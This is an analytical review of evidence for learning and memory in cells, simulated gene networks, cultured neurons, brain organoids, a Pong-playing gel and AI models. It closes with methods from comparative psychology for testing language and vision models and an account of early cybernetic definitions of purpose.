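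The glow is an after-effect of the training and does not by itself show that the kidney cells learned. To test for learning, researchers could let the glow fade, give every dish one identical pulse, and see whether the trained cells respond more strongly than the untrained ones. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study, describes a similar experiment on the cells that produce insulin. They received two 20-minute pulses of glucose, 20 minutes apart, and released twice as much insulin during the second. The first pulse changed the response to the second, but it may have done so only by leaving more insulin ready for release.

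The kidney cells therefore pass one test from the study of memory, the spacing effect, but their later responses have not yet been tested. They also provide little evidence about whether an evolutionary history matters, because the effect arises inside single cells, which did evolve, and the chain of signals is very old and exists in many kinds of cell. Engineers may be able to produce the effect without that history. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and a stronger response to spaced stimuli.

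### Simulated gene networks, and whether evolution matters

Genes switch one another on and off, so biologists often model them as a network. In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory* (2021), Surama Biswas, Santosh Manicka, Erik Hoel and Michael Levin tried to condition computer models of these networks. They looked for one gene whose activation turned on a response gene, and a second gene whose activation did not. They then activated the first and second genes together, and checked whether activating the second alone now turned on the response gene.

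The connections in these models never change, but a hypothetical network of four genes shows how conditioning is still possible. Gene A represents the outcome, B the cue and R the response. R is on when A is on, or when B and a fourth gene, M, are both on. M turns on when A and B are on together and then stays on, so B can later turn on R without A.

| Step | A | B | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
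| Cue before training | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Outcome alone | On | Off | Off | On |
| Cue and outcome together | On | On | On | On |
| Cue after training | Off | On | On | On |

The network would also pass a test with an unpaired control, because M stays off if A and B are on only at different times. But it learns one thing once and can't unlearn it, because nothing in the network can switch M off. An animal's response to a bell fades if food stops following the bell.

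Biswas and colleagues found several kinds of memory in models of real gene networks, including this kind of conditioning. Memory was more common in the biological networks than in random ones built for comparison, which they interpreted as evidence that natural selection has favoured memory in gene networks. Biswas, Wesley Clawson and Levin later used models in which genes can be partly active, and again found that random networks did not match the biological ones. In 2025, Federico Pigozzi and colleagues reported that conditioning such models raised a measure of how far a network acts as an integrated whole.

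Biological networks did better than random ones, which suggests that memory is not just a property of any large enough network and that evolutionary history matters. It does not show that selection favoured memory itself. A skin cell has to remain a skin cell after the signals that made it one have gone, so selection has favoured networks that settle into stable states. A network with several stable states can be pushed from one into another and stay there, which is all that M does. Memory could therefore be a by-product of stability. The choice of models could also contribute to the difference, because biologists tend to publish models of networks that do something interesting, such as switching, whereas random networks are not chosen for what they do.

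All these results come from simulations. They show that modeled gene networks can be conditioned, but the models leave out many of a living cell's genes, as well as its growth and division. If the results hold in real cells, a xenobot could inherit some capacity for memory from frogs, because its cells contain frog gene networks. Each cell would have this capacity, but the xenobot as a whole would have it only if changes in its cells' states altered its behavior.

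### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a single-paddle version of Pong, an early video game in which a player slides a paddle up and down to hit a ball. For their system, DishBrain, they grew brain cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes, with up to about a million cells on each chip. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that depended on where the ball was. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down, depending on where the activity occurred.

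When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The design follows from the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The principle implies that a self-organising system will act to keep its input predictable. If so, unpredictable stimulation should work as a punishment, and the team would not need to find a reward such as food.

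Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the rest. Their main measure was rally length, the average number of hits before a miss. It rose in the mouse and human cultures, but not in chips that held only liquid, in cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball, or in a simulation that moved the paddle at random. The simulated paddle moved more than the neurons' paddle, so extra movement does not explain the improvement. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve either.

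The human cultures started out worse than the chips with no cells, so they were partly catching up. By the last 15 minutes, both the human and mouse cultures had longer average rallies than every control. On a second measure, the number of rallies with more than three hits, the human cultures ended ahead of only the simulation. Of the 399 sessions, 138 came from 11 human cultures and 101 from nine mouse cultures. Sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another, so a statistical test that treats them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

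A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the original feedback of bursts and unpredictable stimulation. For others, the team replaced it with silence of the same length, after which the ball restarted. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced back after a miss. All three groups received the same kind of information about where the ball was, but only the group with the original feedback improved significantly during a session. This is the best evidence in the study that the neurons learned.

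But the groups also differed in how much stimulation they received. Four seconds of irregular pulses might make neurons more excitable, or strengthen the links between the parts of the culture that receive signals and the parts that move the paddle, whether or not the pulses follow a miss. It would help to test this with a yoked control, in which each culture has a partner that receives the same feedback regardless of how the partner plays. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in stimulation and suggest that future work use stimulation that does not depend on the game.

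Reversing the feedback would be an even better test. If the unpredictable stimulation followed hits and the regular burst followed misses, a culture that learns from consequences should get worse at Pong, while one that improves because stimulation makes it more excitable should still get better.

The improvement did not clearly carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session. Kagan and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because neurons from the cortex do not specialise in long-term memory. The change may therefore have lasted only minutes. The experiment is good evidence of short-term learning from consequences, but it is not conclusive because it had no yoked or reversed group.

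Earlier work with cultured neurons makes the result more plausible. In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom stimulated cultures of rat neurons until a chosen group of cells responded quickly enough, then stopped the stimulation. Over many rounds the cells responded sooner, which resembles escape training. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* later compared DishBrain cultures with reinforcement learning programs and found that the cultures improved more when both had the same small amount of play. That comparison concerns the speed of improvement, so it does not make up for the lack of a yoked group.

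### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of Kagan and colleagues' paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". The paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but to most readers the word means the capacity to feel. In 2023, Fuat Balci and a large group of other neuroscientists objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the results did not justify the words "intelligence" and "sentience", and that such claims could mislead the public. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms, and that the field needed to agree on a shared vocabulary.

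The critics have the stronger argument about the title. A *Stentor* that habituates to taps is probably sentient by the paper's definition, which few readers would expect from the word. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, also uses the word without that definition in its full title, which refers to "silicon sentience". The criticism does not affect the data, because no measurement in the experiment tested for feeling.

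### Brain organoids that read Braille and balance a pole

The Braille experiment that McRae reports had a different design. Researchers at the University of Bristol turned signals from a touch sensor into electrical pulses, delivered them to human brain organoids and recorded the response. A computer program then used the recordings to identify which letter the sensor had touched. It was right 61 per cent of the time with recordings from one organoid, and more often with recordings from three combined.

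The organoids got no feedback about whether an answer was correct. They only had to respond differently to different letters, and the computer learned which letter went with each response. A liquid can also do what the organoids did. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka played recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into a bucket of water as vibrations, and a simple program learned to use the ripples to distinguish the words. The Braille system's accuracy is therefore evidence that organoids are sensitive to differences between stimuli. To show that the organoids had learned, the team would have to find a change in the organoids themselves, for example by keeping the computer's settings fixed and checking whether accuracy rose with practice.

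Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave feedback to organoids made from mouse cells. Each organoid controlled a simulated cart and had to move it to keep a pole on top from falling. In one condition, when an organoid did badly, the team sent it a burst of training pulses through electrodes that a learning program chose based on what had helped before. In the other conditions, the pulses were chosen at random or not sent at all. Most organoids did best with the program's pulses.

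This experiment is better controlled than the Pong study in one respect, because the group with random pulses also received training stimulation. Extra stimulation alone does not explain the result. However, the program also learns, and it may have found pulses that push an organoid into a state that happens to suit the task, without the organoid itself learning. To separate the organoid's learning from the program's, the team could stop the program and the pulses and measure how long the improvement lasts.

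### A gel that plays Pong

In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) replaced the neurons with a water-filled polyacrylamide gel containing ions, which are charged particles that can move through it. When a voltage is applied to one spot, ions gather there and the gel conducts better. The ions gather fairly quickly and drift apart much more slowly, so the gel retains a record of where the voltage has been applied.

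The team measured this record before they introduced the game. A small test current through the gel was about 0.8 milliamps. It jumped to 2 milliamps when they switched on a stronger voltage nearby, then climbed to 2.4 as ions gathered. The current fell back to 0.8 when they switched the voltage off, but when they switched it on again, the current went straight to 2.4 and kept rising.

For the game, they divided the screen into six regions and matched each to a pair of electrodes. When the ball entered a region, the matching electrodes applied a voltage. Three sensors, for the top, middle and bottom of the screen, measured the current. The computer fitted a curve through the three readings and put the paddle where the curve peaked.

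The team ran 21 gels and analysed the first 2,000 seconds, because the voltage gradually broke the gels down. The share of balls that the paddle hit rose from 50 to 60 per cent in the middle of the screen and from 79 to 87 per cent at the bottom. The paddle rarely missed at the top, probably because of a bias in the equipment. The average rally lengthened from 4.3 hits to 5.1.

In three separate controls, the team scrambled the link between the ball's position and the electrodes, disconnected the stimulation, or used the recorded data to simulate what would have happened if the sensors had been swapped. Performance did not improve significantly in any of them, and it got worse in the simulation. The gel's improvement therefore seems to depend on accurate information about the ball.

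The statistics are less convincing than they look. The team calculated that an increase in rally length this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. But they exaggerated the improvement by comparing the first 838 seconds with the period from 1,487 to 2,000 seconds, which is centred almost exactly on 1,744 seconds, when the gels performed best. They also pooled rallies from all the gels, although rallies from the same gel are not independent. Comparing each gel's early and late scores, over periods chosen in advance, would be more reliable.

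Much of the gel's success does not depend on memory. The paddle covers a third of the screen, so random placement should hit about 33 per cent of balls, but the gels hit at least 50 per cent from the start. The team had arranged the electrodes and the formula so that more current near the ball would move the paddle towards it. As ions built up along the ball's usual paths, the paddle's range of positions became more like the ball's.

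Strong and colleagues call this "memory" and do not claim to have demonstrated learning. In Physics World's *Electro-active material 'learns' to play Pong*, Strong says the next step is to find out whether they can show "specifically that learning is occurring".

### What did the neurons do that the gel did not?

Both systems got better at Pong, so we cannot tell from their scores alone that one learned and the other did not. They differ in what their improvement depended on.

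| | Neurons | Gel |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | A short, regular burst | The game continues |
| After a miss | Four seconds of unpredictable pulses, then a new ball | A new ball |
| What favours hitting the ball | Different feedback for hits and misses | The formula that places the paddle |
| Result without special feedback | No significant improvement | Improvement |
| Later sessions | Improvement starts again | No repeat sessions with the same gel |

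The gel's game most closely resembles the version in which the neurons received silence after a miss. In both, a miss only restarted the ball, though the neurons also had a short pause. The neurons did not improve significantly in that version, but the gel did, which suggests the two systems improved for different reasons. The gel accumulated a record of where the ball had been, and the team's formula turned that record into better play. The neurons also had information about the ball, but they improved only when hits and misses led to different stimulation.

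Strong and colleagues say that the formula supplies the gel's goal. They would expect the same gel and formula to do badly if the task were changed to avoiding the ball. The ions would still gather where the ball had been, and the paddle would still go there. The gel had no way to learn to avoid the ball, because no signal marked a hit as a mistake. The neurons also depended on a fixed rule for turning activity into movement, but the feedback they received gave them a possible way to adapt to a new goal.

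Strong and colleagues suggest adding rewards and punishments to the gel's game. An experimenter could then reverse the feedback for both systems, so that the unpredictable pulses followed hits. If the neurons began to avoid the ball and the gel did not, the case for learning in the neurons would be much stronger. If the gel also avoided the ball but a yoked gel did not, the first gel would have met the same standard.

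Even a clear success with neurons would only partly answer the question about evolution, because Kagan's team gave the cells a new task but relied on their evolved ability to change. The gel has no evolved parts, but so far it has shown memory without learning.

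## Do the tests work on AI models trained on human data?

A language model usually holds a good deal of information about the tests that psychologists give it, because its training text includes textbooks, papers and forum posts that describe them. This makes it different from the gel that played Pong, which had no information about the game before it started. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If a model shown this figure outputs that the top line looks longer, it may have processed the picture in a way that exaggerates that line, or it may have identified the figure and repeated what people say about it.

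Training on human text and people's ratings rewards human-like answers whatever mechanism produces them, so these answers are weaker evidence about mechanism than similar behaviour in a crow. But experimenters can copy a model, reset it and alter its internal workings, which they can't do with a crow.

### Dogs, number tokens and Clever Hans

In 2025, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argued in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that AI researchers should borrow the methods of comparative psychology. Tests designed for people can lead researchers to miss an ability a model has, or to credit it with one it lacks.

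Psychologists once underestimated dogs because of how they tested them. An experimenter put a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, which suggested that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later research found that the dogs were following the container, and that dogs did better in other tests.

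Early language models had a comparable problem with arithmetic. Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. Cutting 1234567 into threes from the left produces 123, 456 and 7, which don't line up with the thousands and millions in other numbers. Cutting from the right produces 1, 234 and 567, which do. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse reported in 2024 that cutting from the right greatly improved the arithmetic of the models they tested, so part of the weakness came from how the software split the numbers.

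The standard warning against overestimating a subject is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged the ability genuine, and Hans could answer even when his trainer was absent. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found the explanation by 1907. Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if the questioner's face was out of sight. The horse had been watching for slight changes of expression that came at the right number of taps. Pfungst could not suppress these changes even when he tried.

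A language model can get the answer from its training text, just as Hans got it from his questioner's face. The nearest equivalent of Pfungst's first control is therefore to ask a question whose answer nobody has written down.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are a modern Clever Hans. Some classifiers named objects as accurately as people but failed when the pictures were changed in ways people could not see, apparently because they relied on textures and other superficial patterns. This evidence comes from a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, so it does not show how the vision models of 2026 work. The comparison with Hans is also loose, because Hans got the answer from a person, whereas the classifiers got it from the picture. The classifiers did sort objects, but their rule failed on altered pictures that people would still classify correctly.

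### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell proposes six principles for testing machines, drawn from research on animals and babies:

1. Notice your own tendency to see human traits in the subject.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability generalises.
4. Ask what mechanism produced the score.
5. Distinguish performance, which is the score, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.
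6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Research on babies shows how long it can take to control for other explanations. In 2007, a team reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill to a puppet that pushed it down. In 2012, another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's lead researcher disputed this result in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are unfortunately rare in AI research.

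Changing the test questions exposed a weakness in some early language models. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as people on most of a set of analogy tests. In one, the task was to change "pqrs" in the same way that "abc" changes to "abd". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its early successors did much worse.

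### Right answers from the wrong rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, applied several of these principles to grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The team tested three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received the grids as tables of numbers that stood for colours, and had to state the rule as well as produce the answer.

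With access to programming tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 76 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. Its rules were less human-like. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and a person described it that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the numbers were meant to be arbitrary.

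In Mitchell's summary, models stated the intended rule for about 70 per cent of their correct answers, and people for about 90 per cent. In the paper, about 27 per cent of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. But the team could not classify about 19 per cent of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference may be smaller than in Mitchell's summary. People might also have used number-based shortcuts if they had received tables of numbers, but nobody had tested this.

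The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, but a rule invented afterwards to fit the grid would match it too.

The scores could also make the models look worse than they were. When o3 received pictures instead of numbers, it produced 29 per cent of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly, sometimes because it misjudged the size of the grid.

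ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on its answers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles on the same concepts. Eight models with downloadable weights averaged 54 per cent on the old puzzles and 31 per cent on 1,600 new ones. Training on the old answers could explain part of the drop, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the original counting puzzles usually require a separate bar, while the new ones overlay coloured stripes on the grid.

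Another test measures whether a model can use a rule in several ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to write a program for each rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way. But individual models passed all five parts on 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles.

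Part of this drop is expected when a solver must pass all five parts. One that passed each part 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The team also has no comparable human score. Some failures look more like lapses than ignorance of the rule. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five parts, it was given new versions and passed again on 70 per cent of attempts on average. Developers have since released successors to most of these models, so the scores may not describe the best models at the end of 2026.

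### Transitive inference

If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Psychologists call this step transitive inference, and they have tested for it in animals from monkeys to wasps. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) presents a test of transitive inference in OpenAI's GPT-4o as a case study in applying animal research to language models.

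In the verbal versions, the researchers told the model which item was bigger in each neighbouring pair of a seven-item list, then asked about every possible pair. The final version did not mention size.

| Version of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Animals in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback | 40% |

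The logic is the same in all three verbal versions, so the drop for the reversed animals suggests that information about real animals interfered with performance. GPT-4o was also more accurate when the two items were further apart in the list, as people, pigeons and monkeys are. This pattern is useful evidence because a solver that linked the statements one at a time would need more steps for distant items and should do worse on them.

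The version with feedback came closest to an animal experiment. The model chose between two neighbouring words in an ordered list of seven, here called A to G, and was then told whether its choice was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on down to G. GPT-4o mastered these pairs in three to five trials each. After 60 trials, the team tested it on new pairs such as B and F. Each of these words had been correct in one pair and incorrect in another, so the model could not succeed just by choosing a word that had always been correct. It chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

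Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. But the feedback did not logically imply that the words formed a ranking. In rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. If GPT-4o treated the pairs as separate facts, it made no logical mistake.

Animals that pass the test may not be reasoning either. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute over whether they reason or just form associations. If they form associations, feedback could give items near the top of the order more value than items near the bottom, so an animal would choose B over F without comparing them logically. GPT-4o's failure may therefore show only that it did not generalise from feedback as pigeons do. The result also comes from ten rounds of training with one old model.

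### Measuring a model's vision

Researchers can give a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, something close to an ordinary eye test. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) did this with eight open models in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed the models images of random noise with light and dark patches of a chosen fineness, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" The threshold was the contrast at which a model said "yes" half the time. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50.

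Human sensitivity is highest for patterns with about four to six light-dark cycles per degree of vision, and falls for both coarser and finer ones. The models' sensitivity curves correlated with the human curve at between 0.31 and 0.86. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched the shape of the human curve best, but its absolute sensitivity was among the furthest from human levels.

Rewording the question changed some models' results on the same images. New wording could make a model more likely to answer "yes" without changing what it detects. Signal detection theory would separate a change in willingness to answer "yes" from a change in detection, but the team fitted a curve that assumes a model never answers "yes" to a blank image. The comparison with people also depends on the team's choice to count 64 pixels as one degree of visual angle, since a model has no viewing distance. If they had chosen 32, every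 pattern would have had half as many cycles per degree, and the models' curves would have shifted relative to the human one.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, measured how a model's estimates grow with the stimulus. GPT-5.5 gave a number to one image and then judged a second image relative to it. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens found that people's estimates in such tasks follow a power law:

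estimate = k × intensity^α

If α is 1, doubling the intensity doubles the estimate. Stevens found that people's α for area is about 0.7, so they judge a square with twice the area to be only about 1.6 times as big. GPT-5.5's α was between 0.985 and 1.001 for length, angle and the areas of circles and squares. In this respect its estimates were more accurate than people's, even though it was trained on human data.

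GPT-5.5's estimates for shades of grey increased as the patches became lighter, although Yang and Chen's scale ran the other way. The numbers resembled the codes computers use to store greys, from 0 for black to 255 for white. GPT-5.5 may therefore have learned this scale from text about computers, which would also explain why its responses do not look like a measurement of brightness in people.

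*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on 236 tasks, such as judging the size of objects at different distances. The models averaged 72 per cent on shape constancy, 59 per cent on colour and 58 per cent on size. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, exceeded 90 per cent overall, and those two have since had several successors.

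A correct answer to one of these tasks is weak evidence of constancy. A model shown a photograph of a near car and a distant car might answer that they are the same size because cars usually are. To rule this out, an experimenter could include pictures in which the distant car is a toy, with enough depth cues to reveal its size. A model with size constancy should notice that the toy is smaller, while one that relied on general facts about cars should miss it.

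### Illusions in new drawings

Illusions are among the best-known pictures in psychology, so a model's answer may come from its training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* by altering 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed. For example, one illusion makes two equal discs look unequal by surrounding them with circles, but in the altered version the discs can really differ in size.

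GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 92 per cent of the original illusions but only 4 per cent of the altered versions. It often answered as if it had seen the famous figure. On plainer pictures, without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion, its accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 52 per cent after the same kind of change. GPT-5 was therefore poor at detecting some of the changes even in plain pictures, but its accuracy dropped about twice as much on the illusions. Other models failed differently. One small Qwen model's accuracy dropped far less on the illusions than on the plain pictures, which suggests that poor vision contributed more to its errors than memory did.

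In November 2026, Watanabe published *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, which studied two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some had the misleading elements reversed, so that the illusion should favour the other answer, and others had those elements removed. The models gave 460,800 answers in all.

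When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or similar questions about other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. In pictures without the misleading elements, it also found real differences of 10 per cent in at least 99 per cent of trials. But when asked how the figures looked, it often gave the answer that people give, even when the question stated the truth. When the question did so and extended reasoning was switched on, 85 per cent of the answers that picked a side chose the one the illusion favours.

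Reversing the picture reversed many of Sonnet's answers, so it was not just repeating "top" or naming the line it had seen most often in textbooks. But it could still have learned from its training text that the line with outward-pointing fins looks longer, then found those fins in the new drawing and chosen that line. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures.

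The models clearly gave some answers because they recognised the figure. The Kanizsa figure makes people see a triangle that isn't there, because three discs with missing wedges seem to lie at its corners. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which should stop people seeing a triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 per cent of trials.

An experimenter could test whether the arrowheads really bias a model's estimates of length by adding them to lines that differ slightly in length. The top line could be 1 to 10 per cent longer, with arrowheads that make the bottom line look longer, and the model would be asked which line is physically longer. If the arrowheads distort its estimate, the model will need a larger difference before it chooses the top line than it would without them. If they affect only how it describes appearances, its threshold should stay the same. Watanabe's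 pictures with real differences had no misleading elements, so they don't test this.

### What human-like curves show

A model can imitate human judgements that depend on senses it does not have. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, cites a 2023 study in which Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that language models could predict people's sensory judgements in six areas. The models worked from written descriptions, so they could match the human data without sensing anything.

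A similarity between a model and people is more informative if the model did not learn from people's judgements. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) describes a network trained to estimate how much light each surface in a picture reflects, and compares it with people in a virtual-reality experiment that altered cues such as the brightest surface and the average colour of the scene. Altering most of these cues affected the network much as it affected people. Because the network was trained to estimate a physical property and not to reproduce human judgements, this suggests that it and people use similar information to solve the same problem. In one scene, however, the colour of the immediate surroundings influenced people but had little effect on the network.

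Human-like curves can also come from the statistics of the training data. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones were much more common. The number 10 appears about six times as often as 100, according to the fitted formula. A system that has to encode such data efficiently should represent small numbers more finely, much as Weber's law describes for people. The models Cacioli studied represented numbers this way internally, although no one had trained them to copy human thresholds.

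*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports that an image-based model needed about the same difference in correlation as people did to tell which of two charts showed the stronger correlation. To interpret this match, we need to know whether the model learned from the charts alone or also from people's judgements of them. An experimenter can sometimes find out by training two copies of a model, one with the human judgements and one without. If both match people's performance, copying those judgements is not necessary to explain the match.

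### Learning from training or from a conversation

An AI model's behaviour can change through training or within a conversation. Training alters its weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds. This change persists once the training examples are gone and affects later behaviour, so it meets the usual definition of learning.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model called VARC on their new grid puzzles. With three examples of each rule, it solved 18 per cent of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77 per cent. The test grids were new, so it had not merely stored the answers. But they followed the same rules it had trained on, so the result shows that it learned those rules, not that it can work out new ones.

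A model's weights usually stay the same within a conversation. GPT-4o chose better after feedback in the transitive-inference test because the earlier trials were still part of its input. If someone started a new conversation, the improvement would disappear. PotARCin uses "skill acquisition" for working out a puzzle's rule from a few examples in this way, a much broader use than in most animal research.

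Whether this counts as learning depends on what we take the system to be. The model alone has not lastingly changed, but the model together with the transcript has stored its experience and uses it later. If an experimenter gave the whole transcript to a fresh copy of the model, which had taken no part in the trials, the copy should continue exactly as the original would, apart from random variation. For the model alone, then, the transcript works as one long stimulus. Some products also save notes for later conversations. This makes the change last longer, but whether it counts as learning still depends on whether the notes are part of the system.

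Reporting the two kinds of change separately would be clearest. Standard controls work for both, including a yoked copy that receives the feedback produced by another copy's responses.

A test of blocking would also be easy to set up in a conversation. One group of copies would first learn that a blue lamp predicts a fault in a machine, and then see the blue lamp and a buzzer together before each fault. A control group would see only the lamp and buzzer together. If the first group expected fewer faults than the control group after the buzzer alone, that would be blocking. But the model's training text may include descriptions of blocking, or the model may reason that the buzzer adds no information, so the result would not establish that it learns by prediction error, as rats are thought to.

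Blocking through changes to the weights would be less surprising, because a standard method for training a simple one-layer network makes the same adjustments as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Engineers wrote the training rule, so they don't need blocking to discover it, but they could still use the test to learn how the rule behaves in a larger network.

### Looking inside

Examining a model's internal activity can help decide between explanations that predict the same answers, but finding a pattern there is not enough. Mondorf and colleagues looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents grid puzzles. Its internal activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for puzzles with different operations 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the concepts the puzzles were built around, the figure was 65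 per cent. The team notes that these results are correlations and do not show that the model uses the patterns to find its answers.

Cacioli studied two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their internal spacing of numbers, durations and distances was close to logarithmic, as Weber's law would lead us to expect, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. But both models did no better than chance at comparing durations or distances. With numbers, only Llama behaved in a human-like way, needing a difference of about 20 per cent to tell two quantities apart.

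Cacioli then tested whether the models used these patterns by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to larger numbers, pushing the activity along it, and checking whether the model's choices changed. Pushing in random directions served as a control. In the early layers, the number direction had about four times as much effect as the random ones. In later layers, where the human-like spacing was clearest, it had little more effect than the random ones. The most human-like pattern was therefore not the one that most affected behaviour, although a different kind of intervention might have shown that the models use it.

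The same approach could help explain the illusions. Researchers could look for the internal activity that represents line length in a vision model, check that altering it changes the model's answers about plain lines, and then add the arrowheads. If the arrowheads shifted the representation of length, the model's visual processing would be subject to the illusion. If the representation stayed accurate and only the answer changed, the answer would more likely have come from what the model learned about people.

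## Which general criteria for cognition have been proposed, and do they work?

Tests of constancy or blocking examine one ability at a time, but some researchers have proposed general criteria that apply to any system, whatever its material or origin. Some of these criteria concern purpose or belief, and others concern cognition, consciousness or agency. Four systems show how the criteria differ: a thermostat that controls a boiler, the gel that played Pong, a basal xenobot and a language model.

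### Purpose as feedback

The oldest of these proposals classifies behaviour by a system's input and output and ignores what is inside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and divided it in four steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for its output. It is passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone.
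2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the thing reaches a definite relation to something else.
3. Purposeful behaviour uses feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for such correction.
4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it anticipates where the goal will be. A cat runs towards the place a mouse is heading for, whereas an amoeba only follows.

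Scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback removes this problem. A target-seeking torpedo steers by its present error, the gap between its heading and the target's position. Rosenblueth and colleagues also wanted to classify machines and organisms in the same way, but they denied that every machine is purposeful. A clockmaker builds a clock for a purpose, but the clock's movement is not directed toward any final state.

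They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argued that purpose is a physiological fact in voluntary action, since a person who picks up a glass of water chooses the goal and not the individual muscle movements. This argument doesn't help with a xenobot, which can't report what it has chosen.

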